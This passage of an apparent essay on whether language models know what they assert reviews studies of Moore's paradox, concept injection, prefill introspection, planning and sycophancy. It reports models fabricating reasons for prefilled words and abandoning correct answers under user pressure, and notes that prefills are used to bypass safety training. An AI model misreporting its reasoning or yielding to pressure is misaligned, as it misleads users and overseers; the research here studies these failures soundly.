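The two lower rows are controls. If the classroom story just made the models more lenient, their acceptance of the coherent sentence should have risen about as much, though it had less room to rise if they already accepted it. The last row is the better control because its sentence is also Moorean, but Robin isn't reading any of it. The models were mostly lenient only about the words she was reading, which is hard to explain if they had learned only which strings of words are bad.

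The models may have passed these tests by recalling published work rather than working out the answers themselves. Moore's paradox is famous, and philosophers have discussed at length why reading aloud removes it. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

### A speaker and a listener

Zheng and colleagues used the *Rational Speech Act* framework, a mathematical model of conversation, to find out where the judgements come from. In this model, a speaker chooses what to say given her situation, and a listener infers her probable situation from what she says. For example, if Anna knows when Ben would say something, she can use that to interpret him when he says it.

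The researchers first describe four situations, which they think a good listener should treat as follows:

| Situation | The gate | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What Robin is doing | Could she sensibly say the Moorean sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | It's closed | It's closed | Asserting | No |
| 2 | Closed | None | No view | Asserting | No |
| 3 | Closed | It's closed | It isn't closed | Asserting | Yes |
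| 4 | Not closed | It isn't closed | It isn't closed | Reading aloud "The side gate is closed" | Yes |

In each situation, Robin chooses among four sentences: that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, and the Moorean sentence. She considers only the sentences that the norm of her act permits, and prefers those that tell a listener more. A sentence tells a listener more if it is literally true in fewer situations. The probability that she says sentence u in situation s is proportional to

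A(s, u) / N(u)

where A(s, u) is 1 if the norm permits the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and N(u) is the number of situations in which the sentence is true.

Take situation 4. The norm of reading aloud permits "The side gate is closed", because that is what her notes say, and it permits the Moorean sentence, which adds her own comment. It doesn't permit the other two. "The side gate is closed" is true in situations 1, 2 and 3, so it gets a weight of 1/3. The Moorean sentence is true in situations 2 and 3, so it gets 1/2. Dividing each weight by their sum gives

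- "The side gate is closed": (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40
- the Moorean sentence: (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.60.

The experiment depends only on whether each probability is zero, so the exact numbers don't matter much. A listener who hears the Moorean sentence should rule out every situation in which the speaker would never say it.

Situation 3 returns to the skywalk and separates two of the norms. Robin has good evidence that the gate is closed but can't bring herself to believe it. The justification norm permits her to say that it's closed, while the belief norm permits her to say only that it isn't, which goes against her evidence.

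The researchers asked the models why Robin might have said each sentence, collected about 10,500 suggestions per sentence, and sorted them into twelve situations, including the four above. They then asked each model two separate sets of questions. It rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in a given situation (as the "speaker") and how likely each situation was given what Robin had said (as the "listener").

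As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models agreed best with the belief norm, with or without reasoning. In situation 3, almost every model treated "The side gate is not closed" as something Robin might say. The K2 models with reasoning fitted the justification norm equally well, and three of the four allowed the Moorean sentence in that situation. Only K2 7B without reasoning best matched a norm that lets a speaker say anything true.

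Most models' interpretations as listeners didn't match their own behavior as speakers. The researchers counted two kinds of error. In a *false positive*, the listener considers a situation possible even though the same model, as speaker, would never say the sentence in it. In a *false negative*, the speaker would say the sentence in a situation, but the same model, when told about the situation, judges that it doesn't make sense.

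| | False positives, by family | False negatives, by family |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 2% to 34% | 0% to 25% |
| With reasoning | 27% to 58% | Changed by at most 11 points |

Reasoning made false positives more common in every family. Most false positives came from situations like the third, where the gate is closed but Robin believes it isn't. Only K2 36B matched its own speaker in every situation both with and without reasoning. Qwen 4B and K2 7B did so only without reasoning.

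The researchers also used another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort 1,741 samples of written reasoning into types. With no context, 70% cited a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence. When Robin was reading from notes, 83% reinterpreted the sentence and accepted it, for example by taking the first half as a report of what the notes say. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

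### How much the mismatch proves

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The models judged the same sentence differently when Robin was reading it, so they had learned more than a fact about the sentence. "Sincere assertion implies belief" is itself a requirement on speakers. If Anna asked Ben what was wrong with Robin's remark, he would probably cite the same rule by saying, "Well, if she's telling us it's closed, she must think it is."

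The mismatch between speaker and listener may also partly result from how the researchers measured it. A model may give a small rating to something it rules out, so they needed a cut-off below which a probability counts as zero. They set it at the largest share the model gave to any wrong sentence in two clear situations where only one sentence fits. For Qwen 9B with reasoning, this was the share of about 0.05 given to "I don't know". The same model gave the Moorean sentence 0.04 in situation 3, so it counted as zero.

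But 0.04 isn't zero, and Qwen 9B gave the Moorean sentence a low probability in almost every situation. If we put its published averages into the framework's formula and treat the twelve situations as equally likely, its listener should give situation 3 a probability of about 0.15, and it gave 0.17. Anna might reason in the same way if Ben said that a mushroom is poisonous but that he doesn't believe it. She would never have expected him to say this, but once he has, she has to look for the least unlikely explanation. This explains only part of the mismatch. In another situation, where a sign says that the gate is closed but Robin sees at a glance that it isn't, the formula gives about 0.04 and the model gave 0.11.

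It's also doubtful that the speaker questions reveal a *norm*. The researchers asked how likely Robin was to say each sentence, and people tend to say what they believe even without a rule requiring it. Someone who thought assertion had no rules could give the same ratings. To test for a norm, the researchers would have to ask whether Robin would be at fault for saying the sentence.

Even the right answer in situation 3 is open to dispute. Haiku cited the rule in all its reasoning about this situation and rejected the Moorean sentence about half the time. Zheng and colleagues count this as applying the rule too rigidly, because they think the context makes the sentence acceptable. But the sentence is unacceptable under the knowledge norm, so Williamson could say that Haiku was right to reject it.

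Zheng and colleagues state several limits. They used one form of Moorean sentence, in English, built from templates. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, so they treat that reasoning as more behaviour to study and don't assume it reveals the mechanism. Larger proprietary models may behave differently. Eleven of the twelve models have openly available weights, and none of those has more than 36 billion parameters.

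A further limit, which matters more for agent's knowledge, is that the models were always judging Robin. Even the "speaker" questions were about what Robin would say. A philosopher who has written a book on Moore's paradox could answer all of them and might still talk in her sleep without knowing that she was saying anything. The reading-aloud test is good evidence that many models can tell asserting from reciting when someone else is speaking, but the third criterion for agent's knowledge requires a speaker to tell them apart in her own speech. A four-year-old who says that the soup is hot may be able to do that without having any idea what is wrong with Robin's sentence.

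### The claims models make themselves

Looking at how a model words its claims brings us closer to the model's own case. On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts more than she is entitled to misleads anyone who uses her claim as a premise. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) applies this to essays and argues that language models word their claims more strongly than their support allows.

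Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human essays all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He counted rhetorical devices and two kinds of hedge. *Genuine* hedges limit a claim or point to its source, like "may" or "some studies suggest". *Performed* hedges only sound uncertain, as when a writer calls a matter complex without saying what is in doubt.

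| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three parallel phrases, per essay | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions, per essay | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Genuine hedges, per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hedges, per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Mismatch score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The mismatch score is meant to show how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its support. With everything counted per sentence, it is

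(rhetorical devices × performed hedges) / (genuine hedges + 1).

The models score nearly twice as high as the experts. Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models, though he had only 12 to 31 essays from each.

But the score depends heavily on the hedges. Doubling only the performed hedges in the experts' essays would raise their average from 0.009 to 0.018, slightly above the models' score. So most of the difference could come from extra empty caution, which is almost the opposite of wording a claim too strongly.

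The larger problem is that Bakhshi counts words without checking whether the claims are supported. "Without question, the death cap is poisonous" is well supported despite its strong wording, while the carefully hedged "Some studies suggest that a silver spoon may detect poison" has almost no support. He also had a language model do the counting, without formally checking its results against human readers. He told the essay-writing models to take a clear position and to engage honestly with uncertainty, and the second instruction could have produced some of the hedges.

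Still, the models left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 8% for non-experts and under 3% for experts, which suggests that some of their hedges are performed. If a model adds "this remains an open question" because essays often end that way, the reader learns nothing from the phrase about how good the model's grounds are. By contrast, when Ben says that a mushroom is *probably* poisonous, he makes a weaker claim than he would without the "probably", and Anna can ask him what he is unsure about.

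A more direct test compares how confident a speaker says she is with how often she is right. Researchers now train some models to state their confidence in words or numbers. Suppose a chatbot calls 100 mushrooms poisonous and says each time that it is 90% sure. If about 90 of them are poisonous, its stated confidence is *calibrated*. If only 60 are, its stated confidence is too high.

A chatbot can be well calibrated without using the evidence it is given. If 70% of the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, it could say "Poisonous, and I'm 70% sure" about every photograph, and its confidence would match its accuracy exactly. Its confidence should also be higher for the mushrooms it gets right than for those it gets wrong. But a weather app can meet both standards with its chances of rain, without any understanding that it is telling people something. A harder test would be to change the chatbot's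 evidence. If Anna sends the photograph again with the base of the stem cropped out, a chatbot that had relied on seeing a cup there should be less sure, and if she asks why, it should mention the stem.

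## Do models know which words they meant to say?

When Ben says "edible" but means "poisonous", he corrects the word, because he already knew what he was going to tell Anna. On many systems, a user or programmer can put a language model in a similar position by writing the opening words of its reply, called a *prefill*. The model then continues as if it had written them. People sometimes use prefills to get round a model's safety training, for example by starting its reply to a dangerous question with "Certainly".

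If someone prefills the word "bread" in a conversation about a painting and then asks the model whether it meant to say that, the model will usually answer no. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model knows what it meant to say. Suppose Anna picks up Ben's phone and texts her sister, "This mushroom is edible." Ben may deny writing the message because he remembers what he was going to write, or because he would never call such a mushroom edible. Anna's sister could also use the second reason if she knows Ben well. Only Ben's memory of what he was going to write meets the first criterion for agent's knowledge, that the speaker's knowledge doesn't come from reading the output.

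### A word the model didn't choose

A language model could answer in either way. As it processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. So when someone asks about "bread", the model might recalculate from the earlier text how likely it was to say "bread", or it might use what it had already computed about its next word before "bread" appeared.

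Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which of these happens in Claude models, which his employer Anthropic makes. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. The user asks which word the model thinks of when it reads a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall."
2. The experimenter prefills the answer with a random word, such as "bread".
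3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment with *concept injection*, which means adding the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations while it runs. To find the pattern for bread, he recorded the model's activations when a user asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. He added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence about the painting. The model now called "bread" an accident less often, and when it accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of bread.

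| Concept injected | When | Effect on Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Typically disowns "bread" |
| Bread | Before the prefilled word | Accepts "bread" as intended more often |
| Some other word | Before the prefilled word | A control; bread has a larger effect |
| Bread | After it, during the question | No similar effect |

The visible conversation is the same in all four rows, so it can't explain the different answers. The last row also shows that the "bread" pattern has to be present before the word appears, and that having it present only while the model answers isn't enough. This is good evidence that the model's answer depends partly on its earlier states and not only on rereading the text.

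It is less clear what those earlier states are. The injected pattern might work like an intention to say "bread", or it might change how the model understands the sentence, so that the painting now seems to have something to do with bread. In the second case, a model that worked out afresh what it would have said could also find "bread" a natural answer. Lindsey checked how well the model could still copy out the sentence, but someone can copy a sentence perfectly and still misunderstand it. He also points out a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention.

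The experiment used 50 random sentence-word pairs and one wording of the question. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, though many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree. Another Claude model judged the answers, and it counted a reply as accepting the word even if the model later took it back. In one example, Opus 4.1 first claimed to have meant "bread" and then withdrew its strange explanation.

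### A topic chosen before the first word

People rarely plan a single word on its own. When Ben starts to answer a question, he more often knows what he is going to talk about. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), G. and Lindsey looked for something similar in models, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

Researchers gave a post-trained model and a base model open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and generated 50 replies to each request. The post-trained model kept returning to a few topics, while the base model spread its replies over many more. The same was true for sports, philosophers and five other subjects. Often, then, the post-trained model had more or less settled on a topic before it produced a word.

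G. and Lindsey then forced a different topic on the model by prefilling, for example, "Haggis is". They measured its uncertainty about each following token by the *entropy*

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and p is that token's probability. For the invented odds of "poisonous", "dangerous" and so on after "The death cap is very", the entropy is about 1.1, if we treat all the leftover tokens as one. If one token had a probability of 99% and another had 1%, it would be about 0.06.

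After the prefill "Haggis is", the post-trained model was more uncertain when the user had asked for any food than when the user had asked for a description of haggis. This held for all eight subjects. In the base model the difference was reversed, so the result isn't just a general effect of asking a vaguer question. It suggests that the post-trained model had a plan and that the prefill disrupted it.

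Post-trained models are also more certain when they process their own writing. G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions and then ran each model on everyone's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, while the base version of Llama showed almost no difference. This effect needn't involve any memory of writing the answers, because a reader who shares an author's habits will find the author's next word easier to guess. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising each incoming word is, which a model could apply to any text.

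Their last experiment asks for an explicit report. The model answers the question and then states whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. Before it gives its verdict, the experimenters replace what the program has stored for the user's question with what it would have stored for a different question. They did this in two directions:

- The user asks for any food, and the model freely chooses one, say pizza. The experimenters swap in the stored results for "Describe haggis". The model now reports, wrongly, that someone prefilled its answer.
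- The user asks for any food, and the experimenters prefill "Haggis is". They then swap in the same stored results. The model no longer reports the prefill.

The first swap produced false reports in all eight subjects, though not always at the same point in the reply. The second swap was tried in five subjects. It reduced the probability of the verdict "prefilled", which had been between 0.56 and 0.99, to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. Both swaps could work even after the answer was complete, when it was too late to change it, so they must have changed the information the model used to report on its answer.

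G. and Lindsey say that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the swap replaces everything the model has stored about the *question*. If the stored question is now "Describe haggis" and the answer is about pizza, the model could detect the mismatch even if it never stored an intention. Similarly, Ben would suspect a prank if his sent messages showed him replying "Pizza is delicious" to a question about haggis.

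This explanation can't be complete, because the model treated "Haggis is" as suspect before any swap, when haggis was a good answer to the question. It might have drawn on a plan to talk about something else, or inferred that it seldom picks haggis. A cleaner test would leave the record of the question alone and change only the part that carries the chosen topic, if researchers can find such a part.

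### Noticing an injected thought

In other experiments, researchers ask models directly whether someone has tampered with them. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the task harder for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked. The model therefore had to rely on what remained in the store. They measured the probability that its next word would be "yes":

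| Probability of "yes" | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document explaining how models might introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how a network can reach its earlier states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. If the document had only encouraged the model to say yes, the first column should have risen about as much as the second. Random patterns of the same size had almost no effect on average. Still, "yes" had a probability below one half, so someone who read only the model's most likely answers could have missed the effect. The signal for "yes" was much stronger in the middle and later layers, before the last few layers weakened it.

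The effect depends heavily on the prompt and the model. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did worse with the document than without it, mostly because it began to report injections that hadn't happened, and its false alarm rate rose to 97%. With the smaller Qwen model, a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked best when the researchers added meaningless filler text. If the 39.9% measures how well the model knows itself, we need an explanation of why filler would improve self-knowledge.

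Models also often notice an injection without knowing what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Right answers also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. This suggests that the model first detects something unusual and then guesses, with the continuing injection sometimes pushing it towards the right word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered some concepts after removing the injection, by asking their model to pick from a list of nine. But they accept that this may show only that traces of the concept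 persist in the network, not that the model recognises them as injected.

Lederman and Mahowald also found a reason to distrust some of the detections. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. But at the better settings it reported even more often that it had received a thought itself, so they conclude that it detects something.

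Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model that reports an injected thought may be detecting only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when they could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

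This is a serious problem for the claim that these models recognise injections as such. It is less serious for the weaker claim that they have access to their own states because, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply, an unusual prompt also changes a model's internal states. Similarly, a person may know that she has a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or it came to her on its own.

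It's also doubtful that success on these tests would be agent's knowledge. A model that detects an injected thought detects something that has happened to it, like someone who feels her leg jerk as she falls asleep. The prefill experiments are more relevant because they concern whether the model meant to say a word. Singh and colleagues' control also has less force there, because a model whose prompt told it to be obsessed with bread could reasonably accept "bread" as its own answer.

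### What base models lack

Base models do badly on nearly all these tests. The ones Lindsey tested on injected thoughts did no better than chance, since they also tended to report thoughts nobody had injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-authored, studied open models and found the same with the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. That model reported an injection 42.3% of the time when there was none and about as often when there was one.

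The same study used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published copies from successive stages of training. The model still couldn't distinguish the two cases after fine-tuning on good answers. It could do so, modestly, after *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't work, so the ability seems to need something more like correction than demonstration. But the corrections didn't have to concern the model's own states, because preference pairs from any single subject area produced some ability.

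The researchers also found part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and, when active, suppress other features that would push the answer towards "no". When they removed the tendency to refuse requests, which post-training had instilled, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Post-training seems both to create the ability and to make the model less likely to report what it detects.

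Post-training also matters to whether a model *meant* a word for a simpler reason. Suppose a model gives twenty words a probability of 5% each, and the program draws one of them. Before the draw, there was no particular word that the model was going to say. G. and Lindsey found that the post-trained Llama had an entropy of 0.02 or less at half of the positions in its own replies, which means that one token was nearly certain. It usually makes sense to ask which word such a model was about to produce. When the program draws an improbable word instead, that is perhaps the closest a language model comes to a slip of the tongue without anyone's interference.

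### Habits nobody told the model about

Some models can describe habits they acquired in training. Lindsey recounts a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked how they decide between two lotteries, the models used words such as "risk-seeking", though nobody had told them they had this habit. In another study that year, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different features of the options. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

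These reports meet the first criterion in one way, since the models didn't infer their habits from a record of what they had done. But someone can know they have a habit without knowing when they are acting on it. Ben may know that he interrupts people and still not notice that he is interrupting Anna. Singh and colleagues add that the models in Plunkett's study may have stored facts about themselves during training, without monitoring anything as they decide, just as Ben might remember that his teachers called him impatient.

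The risk-seeking models may not even need stored facts about themselves. Lindsey reports that adding a single pattern to a model's activations was enough to make it both take risks and describe itself as taking them. He sees this as a sign of introspection. But a pattern that made everything to do with risk more prominent could also have both effects without introspection, much as someone who has been reading adventure novels might bet recklessly and call herself adventurous.

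*Looking Inward*, a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues, tried to rule out the possibility that models predict themselves using only observed behaviour. The researchers trained one model to predict what it would do, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first still predicted itself better than the second did. Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that models predict any similar model well, and that each model is most similar to itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that, on new tests, leading models do have special access to their own ways of responding. If so, a model can predict what it would say, but this doesn't show that it means to say it, since a man with a vocal tic can also predict words he doesn't mean to say.

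### A forecast or a plan

The second criterion requires that the knowledge help to produce the output. In the prefill experiment it didn't, because the experimenter chose the word. The question is whether the state the model uses afterwards is the one that would have produced the model's own word if the experimenter hadn't intervened.

Lindsey's results are mixed on this point. In a separate experiment, he injected a concept while a model read a sentence, then let it answer freely. The model often named the injected concept as the word it was thinking of, so a state of this kind can lead a model to say a word. But this worked best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers. Injection was best at making the model accept a prefilled word just past the halfway point, and it had no such effect at two thirds.

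This could mean that one process produces the word and a separate one later judges whether it was intended. The judgement would then be like the man's forecast of his tic. Or a plan might form halfway through the network, where the later check can detect it, and then lead to the word in the layers above. An injection two thirds of the way through would come too late to affect the check but early enough to change the word. Researchers could support the second explanation by showing that the same injection at the same layer makes the model both say "bread" when it is free to choose and accept "bread" when someone else has chosen it.

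Researchers could also ask the model which word it had meant. After his slip, Ben disowned "edible" and supplied the word he had meant. If a model named the word it would have produced, and named a different one when researchers changed its earlier state, it would look much more like the shopper who knows what should have been in the basket.

### A consistency check

Lindsey himself suggests a mundane explanation of the prefill result. While processing the text before "bread", the network predicts the next word, and the program stores traces of that prediction. When the user asks whether "bread" was an accident, part of the network compares the word with those traces. If the word matches them, the model says that it meant the word, and otherwise it apologises. Such a check would help spot prefills, and it needn't involve any idea of what it is to mean something.

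We could program a phone keyboard to do something similar. It predicts Ben's next word, so it could flag the word he types if it had given that word a low probability. But nobody would say that the keyboard knows what Ben meant.

A defender of the model may reply that Ben's self-knowledge must have a mechanism too. Presumably something in his brain compares the word he planned with the word he hears, and we don't conclude from this that he never knew what he meant to say. People's reports about themselves are also less reliable than they seem, and a model that invents a reason for having said "bread" is doing something people do too. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and make up plausible explanations.

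The reply shows that finding a mechanism doesn't refute a claim to knowledge, but it doesn't show that this mechanism is enough for knowledge. Unlike Ben's predictions, the keyboard's aren't the source of the text. A language model is more like Ben in this respect, because its predictions determine the words when it writes its own response. So the keyboard comparison fits a prefilled response better than an ordinary one.

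Singh and colleagues also require a model to *represent* its own state as a state. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Their requirement is a reasonable standard for introspection as inner observation. But agent's knowledge isn't observation of any kind, so a model with a perfect view of its own activations might still know what it is doing only as an observer would.

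None of these experiments tests the third criterion, which concerns the act as an assertion. A model that gives the first word it thinks of makes no claim, whether the word is "bread" or "wall". An answer about haggis does contain claims, but the experimenters changed its topic, and a lecture, a recitation and a joke can all have the same topic. To test the third criterion, they could have a model produce "The side gate is closed" in two conversations, once as its own answer and once as a line it is reading aloud. They would then alter only the stored state that distinguishes the two, and ask the model whether it had been telling anyone that the gate was closed.

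## Do a model's claims guide what it does?

Anna could learn how well Ben grasps his claim about the mushroom by watching what he does next. She would start to doubt his grasp of it if he sliced the mushroom into the stew, said it would be nice on toast, or took the claim back just because she frowned. Researchers can similarly check whether a model accepts what follows from its claims, rejects what they rule out, acts on them when it has the means, and withdraws them only for a reason. A model could pass all these tests with nothing at stake, so they concern practical significance in the weak sense.

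### Correct definitions and wrong examples

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. When a user asked it to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. It then agreed that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures *potemkins*, after the story of Potemkin's sham villages. They argue that a short exam can test a person because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a correct answer that would show that a person understands a concept may be only weak evidence that a model does.

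The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They did much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
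| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate looks worse than it is, because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1.

In another experiment, each model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a new conversation which it was. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for contradicting itself, on a scale where guessing scores 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, scored 0.04 but still got about half of the editing questions wrong. So a model can agree with itself almost perfectly and still misapply a concept.

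Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Their view is convincing when the mistake is a word that plainly doesn't rhyme, but plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and couldn't write one. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't assume the failure rates hold for the models of late 2026, though the lesson that a correct definition is weak evidence of inferential mastery should last longer.

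### Which button to press

A speaker can also work out exactly what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 27B a set of buttons that paid out varying rewards, and 50 presses in each game. To do well, it had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others. A standard method gives each button a score, which in one common version is

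average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of those on this button. The player presses the button with the highest score, and an untried button always counts as the highest.

Suppose that after nine presses, red has given an average reward of 0.5 over eight presses, blue has given a reward of 0.3 on its only press, and green is untried. Red scores 0.5 + 0.74 = 1.24, and blue scores 0.3 + 2.10 = 2.40. The player should press green.

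The researchers told the model to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button it had *already tried*, blue in this example. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.) *PaperGuide* (2026) tested the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on a similar game with three buttons. When that model reasoned correctly, it made the correct choice 41.6% of the time.

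*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a milder failure, in which models write a correct program for solving a problem but make mistakes when they carry out its steps themselves. Running the program on an ordinary computer avoids the mistakes. This failure has a more innocent explanation, as when a person who can explain long division loses her place halfway through a sum. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma's failure, because Gemma had already done the sum and only had to name the button.

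Reasoning seems to help newer models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether a model judges that it needs a tool, such as a search engine, with whether it calls the tool. The measure is

(share of cases with the right judgement and the wrong action) − (share with the wrong judgement and the right action).

For Qwen3-235B, this difference was 42.58 percentage points in the ordinary version and 1.96 in the version that reasons first. The ordinary version often failed to act on correct judgements, while in the reasoning version the two groups were nearly equal in size. Judgement and action can still disagree often when the result is near zero. A model with 20% of its cases in the first group and 18% in the second would score 2.

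### Twenty-six weeks of orders

The best evidence on models closer to the current ones comes from *STOCKTAKE* by Deb and Krishnan (2026), who work for the company QpiAI. They had four models manage the stock of a simulated import business for 26 weeks. Each week, the model received a set of figures, wrote an assessment of what was happening, and placed an order. The figures gave unreliable signs of six hidden conditions, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier.

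The researchers compared each model's costs with those of two simple programs. One topped up the stock to a fixed level and ignored every warning sign. The other worked out the probability of each hidden condition from the same figures the model saw, though it also had the exact odds built into the simulation, which the models knew only from a description. A model's skill is

(cost of the fixed rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the fixed rule − cost of the calculating program).

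It is 0 for a model that does no better than the fixed rule and 1 for a model that matches the calculating program.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected most of the problems, usually within a week, but two of them had higher average costs than a rule that doesn't detect problems at all.

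In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 went wrong as follows:

1. In week 16, it correctly said that the port was congested, and it skipped that week's order by sea.
2. It placed some later orders, which got stuck behind the port.
3. By week 22, its shelves had been empty for two weeks. It wrote that 104 units were already on their way, that ships were still waiting 15 days, and that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline. It ordered nothing.
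4. It ended with four weeks in a row without stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The calculating program had kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

Deb and Krishnan present this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but the diagnosis did guide the model's actions, since it led the model to stop ordering. The model missed another consequence of the same claim, which was that if the port was blocked, the 104 units behind it couldn't fill the shelves. So the failure was partly one of inference. It was also limited, because the run cost $8,539, less than the fixed rule's $9,101 but more than the calculating program's $6,932, which gives a skill of 0.26.

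DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks. It ordered 80 more units even though customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way.

The study also reports that the models ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. These rates are less informative than the skill scores. All four models ran out more often when they had named a problem than when they had missed one, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. Each model played each of the 50 scenarios only once.

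### Giving way without a reason

Brandom holds that speakers must answer a challenge, but a challenge isn't evidence that they are wrong. If Anna asks Ben whether he is sure, perhaps he should look at the mushroom again, but if he sees what he saw before, he should keep his claim.

Language models have often abandoned correct answers when users question them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a study by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4% to 11% of answers, but false assertions by the user changed 15% to 34%.

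The strongest models of autumn 2026 hold to their claims even more firmly. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student shows a model a correct solution to an engineering problem and insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the solution 96.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.5%. A model may reject a correct solution because it can't solve the problem, so the study also gives results for only the problems that each model had solved itself. On these, the proprietary models together rejected 12.4% of the correct solutions, with rates ranging from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 46% figure no longer describes the best models.

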